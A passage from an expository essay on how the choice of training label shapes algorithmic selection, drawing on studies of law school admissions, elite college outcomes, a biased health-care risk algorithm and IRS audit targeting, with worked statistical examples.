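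The example shows only that selection could produce such results. Lempert and colleagues propose the same explanation but admit that they can't prove it. The index predicted law school grades, and grades predicted income. If the index affected income only through grades, its correlation with income would be the product of those two correlations, or 0.14, 0.13 and 0.09 for the three decades. The actual correlations were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.00. This gap is some evidence for selection, since something may have been working in the opposite direction, but the samples are too small to be sure.

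If this explanation is right, a model trained on graduates' incomes would learn that test scores hardly matter. An admissions office that applied it to all applicants would overrate those with low scores, because most of them lack the special strengths of the few low scorers the school admitted in the past.

### Missing replies and arbitrary points

Only 51 per cent of the minority graduates and 62 per cent of the white graduates returned the questionnaire. If unsuccessful people with low index scores were less likely to reply, the survey would understate how well the index predicts income. The researchers could partly check this because they had school records for everyone. After allowing for time since graduation, nonrespondents had slightly lower law school grades, by 0.08 points for minority graduates and 0.12 for white graduates on a scale from 2.0 to 4.5. Directories showed that most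 of the nonrespondents had jobs in law firms, business, government or public-interest work. People who replied only after one or two reminders had similar incomes and service scores to those who replied at once. These checks don't rule out bias, but a large bias seems unlikely.

The service index is a bigger worry. The researchers call its scale "admittedly arbitrary", although they set the points before checking how the index related to grades and test scores. The index leaves out what people do in their main jobs, so a lawyer who defends poor tenants full time for a modest salary gets no points for that work, while a partner in a large firm who does 201 hours of free legal work a year gets the full ten. Mainly for this reason, the type of job explained 11 per cent of the variance in service scores. When the researchers removed pro bono work from the index, that figure fell below 1 per cent.

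The index's point values also affect which group appears to serve more. Minority graduates scored higher than white graduates on the full index. The difference was no longer significant after pro bono work was removed and the white sample was reweighted to correct for its excess of people with low grades. An office that trained a model on this index would rely on a few people's sense of how many points an hour of pro bono work deserves.

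### What an elite college adds to a career

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about academic credentials. They found that test scores and other academic credentials strongly predicted later success among applicants to the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight in the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. The study focused on these colleges and linked admissions files from several American colleges to test scores and income tax records, so they could follow applicants who went elsewhere as well as those who enrolled.

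The study uses three main measures of success: earning in the top 1 per cent of one's age group, attending an elite graduate school, and working for a prestigious firm. A firm counts as prestigious if it employs an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. Leading hospitals and research institutions rank high among these firms.

A graduate's career reflects both what the applicant brought to college and what the college added, and the two are hard to separate because colleges choose their students. In a working paper of October 2023, Chetty and colleagues therefore compared the later careers of applicants whom an Ivy-Plus college admitted from its waiting list with those of applicants whom it turned down from the list. They report that these colleges put about 10 per cent of applicants on a waiting list and later admitted about 3 per cent of those,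 often to fill a particular gap, such as a missing player in the orchestra.

The comparison is fair only if the college wasn't picking the stronger candidates from its waiting list. If it was, other colleges should have preferred them too, so the researchers checked how other Ivy-Plus colleges had judged the same people. Another college admitted about half of the applicants the first had admitted in the ordinary way, but less than 10 per cent of those the first had rejected outright. For people on the waiting list, however, the first college's final decision made no detectable difference to their chances of admission elsewhere.

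This reasoning assumes that the colleges value broadly the same qualities. It would fail if, for example, one college looked for mathematical talent and another for artistic talent, and both talents led to success. Applicants admitted from the lists were also more likely to come from very rich families or to have a parent who had attended the college. The results hardly changed when the researchers excluded these applicants, along with recruited athletes.

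Not everyone who gets an offer from a waiting list accepts it, so the researchers divided the difference in outcomes by the share who enrolled. They then used differences in where rejected applicants ended up to estimate the effect of attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university. According to the published article, attending an Ivy-Plus college raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent (60 per cent in the working paper), nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working for a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller, so the apparent effect of an elite college on income depends on whether one measures average earnings or the chance of very high earnings.

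A model trained on graduates of many colleges would attribute some of this effect to the applicants themselves. An office that trains its model only on its own graduates mostly avoids the problem if the college helps everyone about equally, and the researchers found no significant differences in the effect between groups of students. But income would still measure how well people did rather than how much they gained by attending.

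### Which credentials predict success

To compare applicants fairly, the researchers estimated how each one would have done at an average Ivy-Plus college. They took the applicant's actual outcome and added the estimated difference in outcomes between such a college and the one the applicant attended. Recruited athletes were 2.5 percentage points more likely than comparable applicants to reach the top 1 per cent. The colleges they attended accounted for 2.3 points of that difference, so athletic recruitment itself predicted almost none of it.

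The working paper reports these differences in percentage points, after the adjustment:

| Credential | Top 1 per cent of earners | Elite graduate school | Prestigious firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for the comparison group | 11.4% | 8.4% | 22.4% |
| High academic rating | +3.6 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| High non-academic rating | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Parent attended the college | −1.1 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
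| Recruited athlete | No clear difference | Substantially lower | Substantially lower |

The figures for the top 1 per cent are estimated from where each graduate worked at age 25, because most were still too young for the researchers to observe their later incomes. Admissions officers gave the academic ratings after reading the whole application, and these ratings predicted success even among people with the same test scores. Test scores also predicted success among people with the same school grades. School grades alone were almost unrelated to the outcomes unless the researchers compared students from the same high school, perhaps because schools mark so differently.

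Test scores also predict college grades. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found that, among students of the same race, gender and social background, academic results at these colleges rose about four times as steeply with test scores as with high school grades when both were put on a common scale. This is consistent with the Michigan finding that the index predicts law school grades. The income findings of the two career studies appear to conflict.

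### How far the two studies disagree

The studies seem to conflict partly because of how they report their results. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high academic rating, and that 15.0 per cent of them reach the top 1 per cent, against 11.4 per cent of the others. The high-rated applicants are nearly a third more likely to reach the top 1 per cent, but the correlation between having a high rating and getting there is only about 0.05. Sorting people into two groups on each measure lowers the correlation, which would be about 0.1 on continuous scales. The Michigan correlations with income are each based on 327 to 377 graduates per decade, so they have margins of error of roughly 0.1, and all three are consistent with a true correlation of 0.1.

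The samples differ too. Lempert and colleagues studied only graduates of Michigan's law school, while Chetty and colleagues compared everyone the Ivy-Plus colleges had admitted or waitlisted, including those who went elsewhere. Selection for compensating strengths affects both groups, but it probably affects the Michigan graduates more, which would push the Michigan correlation with income closer to zero. In the Ivy-Plus study, this selection would make academic ratings look less useful than they are, so it can't explain why they predicted success.

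The choice of sample might explain why non-academic ratings predicted nothing. The researchers left out applicants whom the colleges had rejected outright, because they were not close to getting in. Someone with a low non-academic rating who still came near an offer probably had other strengths, and controlling for high or low academic ratings accounts for only some of them. Similarly, an applicant whose parent had attended the college could get in with a weaker file. The results suggest that applicants whom colleges favoured for non-academic strengths or a parent's attendance did no better than the others they were seriously considering, which is the comparison a college needs if it wants to change whom it admits. They don't show that leadership or energy is useless in a career.

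The most plausible explanation for the gap may be that nearly all the Michigan graduates had chosen law. High test scores may help people enter well-paid professions but make little difference to how much one lawyer earns compared with another. The measures of income may also account for some of the gap, since a logarithmic scale gives less weight to enormous incomes and academic ability might matter mostly for reaching the very top. This is less plausible because Lempert and colleagues also tried income in plain dollars, which gives the highest earners more weight, and found its correlations less likely to be significant. The LSAT alone correlated with income at only 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, so including undergraduate grades in the index does not explain its weak correlation with income.

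The outcomes in the Ivy-Plus study also favour conventional academic success. Elite graduate schools choose students partly by test scores, as Michigan does with the LSAT, so people who test well at 17 have an advantage on the graduate-school measure regardless of their other abilities. The prestigious-firm measure favours people who make the same career choices as earlier Ivy-Plus graduates, even though the researchers left out each student's own college when ranking firms for that student.

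The Ivy-Plus study has no measure like the service index, so it can't contradict the Michigan results on service. It does show that students from high-income families more often went into finance, consulting or technology, and less often into health, education, government or civic organisations. They reached the top 1 per cent by income more often than students from poorer families, but were no more likely to attend an elite graduate school or join a prestigious firm. Chetty and colleagues think the difference in income may largely reflect choice of career, not ability. Training a model to predict top incomes would still mean labelling graduates who go into teaching as failures.

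The same admissions policy can raise some of the three measures and lower another. Chetty and colleagues simulated removing the advantage that high-income applicants get from their non-academic ratings, after colleges had already stopped favouring the children of former students. This would increase the share of students who go on to elite graduate schools and prestigious firms but slightly reduce the share who reach the top 1 per cent of earners, because students from middle-income families are less likely to earn that much. The researchers don't claim to show which policy is best, since colleges may also want successful sports teams, or graduates who contribute to society in ways that tax records don't show.

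## What it costs to select people by the wrong label

The loss from selecting people by the wrong label depends on how closely the resulting score tracks the criterion and on how few people the office admits. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a short formula gives the loss from these two factors. In some cases the loss is surprisingly small.

### The selection formula

The score S and the criterion V are measured here in standard deviations above or below the average applicant. If they have a correlation of r and are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them, then applicants with a score of s average r × s on the criterion. For example, if r is 0.5, applicants who score two standard deviations above average are, on average, one standard deviation above average on the criterion. The admitted class's average on the criterion is therefore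 r times its average score.

To admit a fraction p of applicants, the office sets a cut-off z that leaves a fraction p of the bell curve above it. Write φ(x) for the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) for the area to its left. The average score above the cut-off is

(1/p) × ∫ x φ(x) dx, from z to infinity, = φ(z)/p,

because the slope of φ at x is −xφ(x). The curve is symmetrical, so φ(z) equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and the class's average on the criterion is

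r × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p.

The factor that multiplies r is 1.4 if the office admits a fifth of applicants and 2.1 if it admits a twentieth. With a perfect score, the office would gain the whole factor, so r is the share of the possible gain that it gets.

Among Michigan's law graduates of the 1970s, an index combining test scores and college grades had a correlation of 0.62 with law school grades, 0.04 with income and −0.19 with service. With these correlations, the fifth of graduates with the highest index scores would average 0.87 standard deviations above the mean for law school grades, 0.06 above for income and 0.27 below for service. A typical graduate in this group would be at about the 81st percentile for grades, the 52nd for income and the 39th for service.

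These correlations come from graduates, so the figures illustrate the formula and don't estimate the effect on applicants. Lempert and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for graduates of other law schools.

The formula also shows when a wrong label is expensive. Let g be the best score for the criterion, which a model would learn if the office had recorded V, and let r₀ be its correlation with V. Whatever part of V is left after subtracting g is uncorrelated with everything in the file. Any other score built from the file can therefore track V only to the extent that it tracks g. If the two scores correlate at c, then r = c × r₀, and using the wrong score costs

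r₀ × (1 − c) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p.

For an office that admits a fifth of applicants, the loss in standard deviations of the criterion is:

| Correlation between the two scores (c) | Criterion fairly predictable (r₀ = 0.6) | Criterion hard to predict (r₀ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| −0.3 | 1.09 | 0.27 |

The last column roughly matches the income data from Michigan, where gender, age at entry and the index together explained just over 2 per cent of the variance. Even a model trained on income would have gained the school only about 0.2 standard deviations of income, so the school had little to lose by training on something else. The wrong label does the most damage when the file contains good information about the criterion and the model doesn't use it.

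### A much better model and a slightly better class

*Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives good grounds for thinking that selecting people by the wrong label does fairly little harm. The researchers studied 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy at a competitive American professional school over nine admission rounds. Their main label was a student's average grade in the compulsory first-semester courses in statistics and economics. Only 2,159 of the applicants enrolled, so the researchers estimated the others' grades from everything else they knew about them.

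One model used past grades and measures of the strength of the applicant's previous university. A second also used scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate school. Adding the test scores nearly doubled R², from 18 to 35 per cent. But in a simulation that admitted the top fifth of applicants under each model, the class's average grade rose only from 3.58 to 3.63.

Part of the explanation is that the gain from selection depends on r, the square root of R², so doubling R² multiplies r by only about 1.4. Here r rose from 0.43 to 0.59, so the formula puts the class 0.83 standard deviations above the average applicant instead of 0.60. Grades in these courses also vary little. Their standard deviation is about 0.3 grade points on the researchers' figures, so the formula predicts an improvement of about 0.07, fairly close to the 0.05 in the simulation. An improvement of 0.05 is larger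 than it sounds, because most students in both courses get a B+ or an A−.

The other part of the explanation is that the two models usually led to the same decision. They disagreed about 13.4 per cent of applicants, most of them close to the cut-off and academically similar. Even so, the choice of model affects many applicants. Each policy admits 20 per cent of them, and a third of those it admits (6.7 per cent of all applicants) would be rejected under the other. The students admitted because of the test scores would average about 0.15 grade points more than those they replaced.

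The improvement shrank further when Gaebler and colleagues gave both models 396 measures that language models and other software had extracted from transcripts, references, CVs and essays. The model without test scores then had an R² of 24 per cent, and adding the scores raised the class's average grade by 0.03. Among students who had enrolled, whose grades did not have to be estimated, the improvement was 0.014, which is not clearly different from zero.

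The programme also wants leaders and public servants, so the researchers tried a composite of four ratings, for academic strength, leadership, service and receptiveness. They rescaled predicted grades to get the academic rating. For the other three, they trained models to imitate the ratings expert readers gave applications in the most recent round. They combined the four using the programme's own weights. Selecting on this composite gave a class average of 15.7 points out of 20 with test scores and 15.5 without them. The gap is about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 when the policies considered only grades. (An appendix gives averages of 16.2 and 16.0, which leaves the gap about the same.)

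The applicants the programme actually admitted averaged 14.9 on the composite, and Gaebler and colleagues conclude that even the model without test scores substantially outperformed the existing process. I give this conclusion little weight because the simulated policy picks people for their high modelled ratings, and the same ratings are then used to judge the result on three of the composite's four parts. An admissions officer who noticed something the model missed would get no credit for it. The composite also doesn't measure what students did later.

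These comparisons vary the model's inputs but keep the target fixed, so both scores estimate the same thing, and the formula implies that they correlate at about 0.43/0.59, or 0.72. The formula also applies to scores trained on different labels, but those scores may correlate less, and their disagreements may not be mostly about borderline applicants. For instance, the gifted test-taker with no initiative in the earlier example was in the top few per cent on the examination but exactly average on the criterion.

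The researchers' tables allow one comparison between targets. The classes chosen on the composite had average grades of 3.58 when selection ignored test scores and 3.62 when it used them. The classes chosen on predicted grades alone, with equivalent information about applicants, averaged 3.62 and 3.64. Switching from predicted grades to the composite therefore lowered average grades by 0.02 to 0.04 points, about as much as ignoring test scores did. However, this is a mild change of target because the composite includes academic strength.

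### Equal weights

An older finding also suggests that rankings are hard to spoil. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reported on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom faculty members had rated from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). A formula predicted these ratings from GRE scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When its weights were fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.38. When Dawes instead put the three predictors on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated with the ratings at 0.19, although he could make that comparison for only 23 students.

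Fitted weights did worse than equal weights because they partly reflected chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimated that an analyst needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights do better on new cases. The statistician Howard Wainer had made a mathematical case for equal weights a few years earlier.

Dawes applied the idea to the problem of a missing criterion. He thought that a graduate school would like to predict what he called "professional self-actualization", which nobody had defined precisely and nobody could assess until at least 20 years after the doctorate. But the school could be fairly confident that intelligence, past accomplishment and an ability to impress colleagues all contribute to it. It could therefore add up test scores, grades and references without training a model on any label.

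This matters for the choice of label because, in a linear model, a label affects the ranking only through the weights it gives to the inputs. Suppose a file contains three ratings, for academic record, references and activities, which all vary equally and correlate with one another at 0.3. A model trained on grades weights them 3, 2 and 1, and a model trained on service weights them 1, 2 and 3. The two scores still correlate at

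(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 × 6) / (0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 6 × 6) = 17.8 / 20.6 ≈ 0.86.

The numerator, 10, is the sum of the products of matching weights. The denominator, 14, is the sum of the squared weights, which is the same for both models. If the file could predict service at 0.6, an office that trained on grades by mistake and admitted a fifth of applicants would lose only about 0.12 standard deviations of service.

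### When the choice of label matters more

Dawes's result requires that a higher value of each predictor be better, whatever the values of the others. A predictor can meet this condition for one label but not for another. If a strong academic record slightly lowers predicted service, so that the service weights are −1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the two scores falls from 0.86 to 0.58. At Michigan, the index was positively related to grades and negatively to service, so no set of positive weights on test scores and college grades could have served both aims well.

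When the index correlates negatively with service, selecting by it does worse than a lottery. Graduates drawn at random would be average for service, while the top fifth by index would be 0.27 standard deviations below average and the top twentieth 0.39 below. A more precise ranking or a more selective school would make the result worse.

Selectivity has a less dramatic effect on the average than one might expect. The next table gives the factor in the formula, and the share of the class that two scores would have in common if they correlated at 0.7:

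| Share of applicants admitted | Factor | Share of the class chosen by both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 56% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 39% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 16% |

Admitting one applicant in a thousand instead of one in five makes the loss from using the wrong label only 2.4 times as large. But selecting by one score then admits almost entirely different people from selecting by the other, because reaching the very top of one ranking takes a good deal of luck as well as whatever the two scores share.

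Gaebler and colleagues note that test scores may matter more at highly selective colleges, and that the results may differ for outcomes such as employment and earnings. Their data provide only weak support for the first point. With the full files, test scores raised the class average by about 0.03 grade points whether the simulated school admitted 30, 20 or 10 per cent, although the formula predicts that the gain grows by half between 30 and 10 per cent. The ceiling on grades may explain this, since at 10 per cent the class already averaged about 3.7 out of 4 and had little room to improve. An outcome with no ceiling, such as income, might behave differently.

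### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. A popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The selection formula doesn't account for this. It assumes a single correlation describes everyone, including people at the extremes, and that this correlation stays the same after the office starts using the score.

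Rare errors can break the first assumption. Suppose the criterion has a standard deviation of 1, and nearly everyone's score equals the criterion plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one file in a thousand, a clerk has entered a mark on the wrong scale, which adds 10 to the score. These errors are unrelated to merit, and the overall correlation between score and criterion is still 0.86.

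| Share admitted | Average criterion according to the formula | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 2.29 | 2.17 |
| 0.2% | 2.73 | 1.51 |
| 0.1% | 2.90 | 0 |

The mistakes would have little effect on whom an office admits if it takes a fifth of applicants, but if it takes one in a thousand, everyone admitted would have a mistake in their file and be average on the criterion. This happens when errors are much more extreme than the real differences between people. Ordinary noise that follows a bell curve doesn't have this effect, because a higher score always predicts a better result on the criterion.

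A score can also fail on cases unlike those in the training data, even when its label is the criterion itself. Suppose the criterion is a student's later contribution, V, which depends on weekly hours of voluntary work, h, as V = h − h²/20. Contribution rises until 10 hours and then falls, because the student has too little time left to study. Past applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 5 hours, and a straight line fitted to them, 0.2 + 0.75h, has an R² of 0.99. Testing on held-back students would not reveal the problem, because they too did between 0 and 5 hours. If future applicants learn that voluntary work raises their scores and do 30 hours a week, the model will predict a contribution of about 23 for each of them. Their true contribution would be −15, which is lower than the 0 of someone who did no voluntary work.

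An office that only ranks the people who happen to apply will rarely meet such cases. The danger is greater if a paid admissions coach searches for whatever scores highest, or if a computer program does so by trying millions of possibilities.

People can weaken the correlation between a score and the criterion without going to extremes. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, and coaching then doubles the score's variance by adding variation unrelated to the criterion. The correlation drops to 0.6/√2, or 0.42, and an office that admits a fifth of applicants gains 0.59 standard deviations instead of 0.84. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that applicants might study differently or apply elsewhere if a school changed its policy on tests, and that their data can't easily capture this. Their finding that selection suffers little from a wrong label therefore applies to applicants who behave as past applicants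 did.

### Counting the people whose result depends on the label

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how many individual decisions depend on the choice of label, which is hard to tell from average losses. An analyst trains one model for each candidate label, puts the predictions on a common scale and averages them, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Giving one label all the weight is the same as choosing that label. The measure, called multi-target ambiguity, is the share of people who get a place under some weightings but not under others.

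Suppose a university has two places and four applicants:

| Applicant | Predicted grades | Predicted service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | Always admitted |
| B | 1.5 | −1.0 | Admitted if grades get more than 58% of the weight |
| C | −0.5 | 1.8 | Admitted if grades get less than 58% of the weight |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | Never admitted |

B's and C's results depend on the weights, so the ambiguity is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Trying every weighting is impractical with thousands of people and several labels, so Watson-Daniels and colleagues use integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices, to find each person's best and worst possible rank.

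The researchers tested different weightings of three labels (a patient's total health-care costs, avoidable costs and number of active chronic conditions) on a partly synthetic copy of hospital records. The result for nearly 5 per cent of patients depended on the weighting. When the researchers instead used one label at a time, switching between all the models that predicted it almost as well as the best one could change the result for only about 1 to 2 per cent.

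The paper appears to calculate the two figures differently. It defines the first as a share of all patients, but the formula it cites for the second divides only by the patients the original model selected, so the ratio between them is unreliable. If the researchers used these definitions, the true gap is probably wider, because 2 per cent of a small selected group is very few people.

When the researchers selected the 10 per cent of patients at highest risk, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting. This proportion rose as they selected more people, as it does in the table for two scores above. They argue that such stability is a strong justification for a decision, because no acceptable model would have reversed it. But the justification depends on the quality of the labels, because the measure also counts a rejection as stable when all three labels understate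 the patient's illness.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also compared how well the models served the hospital when each selected the top 3 per cent of patients. When the label changed, the selected patients' share of all costs or illnesses changed by less than 5 percentage points, but the proportion of Black patients among them changed by more than 10 points.

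## How the label decides which people are chosen

The racial make-up of the selected patients can shift like this when the label relates to the criterion differently in each group.

Suppose a hospital has ten places on a care programme for its sickest patients, and two groups of 100 patients who are equally ill. In each group, five patients have five illnesses, ten have four, and the rest have one or two. Treatment costs $2,000 a year per illness in group A but $1,500 in group B, whose members live further away and see doctors less often. A model predicts next year's costs perfectly.

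| Patients | Illnesses each | Predicted cost each | Places if ranked by illness | Places if ranked by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in group A | 5 | $10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 in group A | 4 | $8,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 in group B | 5 | $7,500 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 in group B | 4 | $6,000 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by cost lowers the average number of illnesses among those chosen from 5 to 4.5, a fairly small loss, but it cuts group B's share of the places from half to zero. E[Y | V] is 2,000V in group A and 1,500V in group B, so a patient in group B has to be a third sicker to get the same score.

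The model doesn't need a patient's group as an input, because an address or last year's bills may indicate it. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, points out that a label can be right on average and still be biased between groups. For example, relative to the average of $1,750 per illness, cost overstates need in group A by as much as it understates need in group B.

### Health-care cost as a proxy for need

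*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of bias in commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to roughly 200 million people a year.

The software predicts a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims data include age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the care programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th for it. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

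At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same scores. Based on estimates from earlier studies, the difference in diabetes severity corresponds to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

Testing the software's scores against its label, cost, would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The software was therefore close to calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score had about the same average cost whatever their race. This helps explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider bias from a mismeasured proxy harder to detect than other kinds.

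Simple averages would have been misleading too. Care for Black patients cost more than care for white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and Black patients had slightly higher scores. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

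Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even insured patients may lack transport, time off work or childcare, and Black patients trust the health system less. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year the software was meant to predict, so a hospital that retrained a model would probably not reach 46.5 per cent.

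### What happened when the label changed

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what proportion of those patients were Black.

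| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as "notably similar", which seems to overstate how well the cost model does. With the same number of places, the model trained on chronic conditions selects patients who account for about 40 per cent more illness than those the cost model selects (14.8 against 10.5 per cent of the total). The proportion of Black patients among those selected is also nearly twice as high.

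The right label depends on what the programme is for. The researchers think that predicting total cost is reasonable in some respects, because the programme partly aims to save money. But the evidence suggests that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs. A hospital that wants to manage long-term illness has a reason to predict the number of chronic conditions, although that count misses undiagnosed illness. Choosing any of these labels assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care.

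Doctors' discretion corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Chance could easily account for the difference. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2 per cent.

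When Obermeyer and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's inputs and training method but replaced cost as the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. A large reduction is to be expected, because the new label includes health, which the test for bias also measures. Still, the result shows that the manufacturer could remove most of this bias without using race or inventing a new learning method.

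### Looking for the same bias elsewhere

The problem seems to extend beyond one manufacturer. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that biased algorithms are in use throughout the health-care system. Organisations that ask for help with bias may have more of it than others, so we can't tell from this work how common biased algorithms are.

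A proposal published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, would have regulators check whether an algorithm's scores predict its ideal target accurately and equitably. Regulators would need only the scores from companies, which could keep the workings of their software secret. The check would detect label bias, which a comparison of the scores with the label would miss, but someone would have to define the ideal target and measure it for at least a sample of people.

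*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure based on how well a model can learn from each group's data. The measure differed significantly between Black and white patients in the high-risk group when predicted costs defined that group, but not when predicted chronic conditions did. But among lower-risk patients, it differed by race in every comparison, so it is less useful there.

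### Which tax errors to look for

A hospital uses cost because it has no direct record of need. Auditors at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, can measure several kinds of error, all of which matter in law, so the agency has to decide which kind to look for.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, and tested their assumptions on taxpayers whose race appeared in other government records. Because these estimates are imperfect, they report a range: the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. That is large compared with the overall audit rate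 of 0.54 per cent.

Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. The IRS audits claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to face an audit. Differences in unpaid tax don't explain it either. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate in each of ten groups sorted by how much tax they had underreported.

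To find the cause, they simulated different ways of choosing claimants to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the problem that the IRS otherwise discovers errors only on returns it chose to examine. The results depended on what the simulated algorithm was looking for:

- **Overclaimed refundable credits.** Black claimants faced audits at a higher rate than other claimants. The IRS has publicly reported that the model behind its main audit programme for these claimants has this aim.
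- **Total underreported tax.** Black claimants faced audits at a lower rate than other claimants.

The claimants who underreport most are disproportionately not Black, and they tend to have substantial business income and hide so much of it that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. An algorithm that looks only for overclaimed credits gives them too little priority, because much of what they owe is tax on the hidden income. Returns from Black claimants appear more likely to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes lead to large corrections to the credit.

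If the IRS predicted total underreported tax and audited the same number of claimants, it would find more unpaid tax. The average audit would cost more, because more audits would examine business income and fewer would check whether a child qualifies. An agency with a fixed budget might therefore prefer to predict tax recovered per dollar spent, which could rank claimants differently again. The cheapest audits, conducted by post, can also be hard on poorer families, because the IRS typically freezes their refunds during the audit and generally rejects the claim if they don't reply in time.

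The choice of target explains only part of the difference in audit rates. Black claimants overclaim credits more often, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the difference in audit rates is larger than this would imply. They offer tentative evidence that some inputs, such as indirect signs of who has custody of a child, predict errors less well for some groups than for others.

### Whether there is an error, and how large it is

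Even an agency that has chosen which errors to look for must decide whether the label should be a yes or no or an amount. Suppose it has time to audit one of three returns:

| Return | Chance of an error | Tax underreported if there is one | Expected underreported tax | Expected overclaimed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doubtful claim for a child | 80% | $3,000, all of it credit | $2,400 | $2,400 |
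| B: possible hidden business income | 40% | $15,000, including $4,000 of credit | $6,000 | $1,600 |
| C: careless records of small jobs | 90% | $300, including $100 of credit | $270 | $90 |

A model trained to predict whether a return contains an error would choose return C. Even if every model were perfectly accurate, one trained to predict the amount of underreported tax would instead choose B, and one trained to predict overclaimed credit would choose A.

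A yes-or-no label teaches a model the probability of an error, P(error). An amount teaches it the expected size, which is

P(error) × average size when there is an error.

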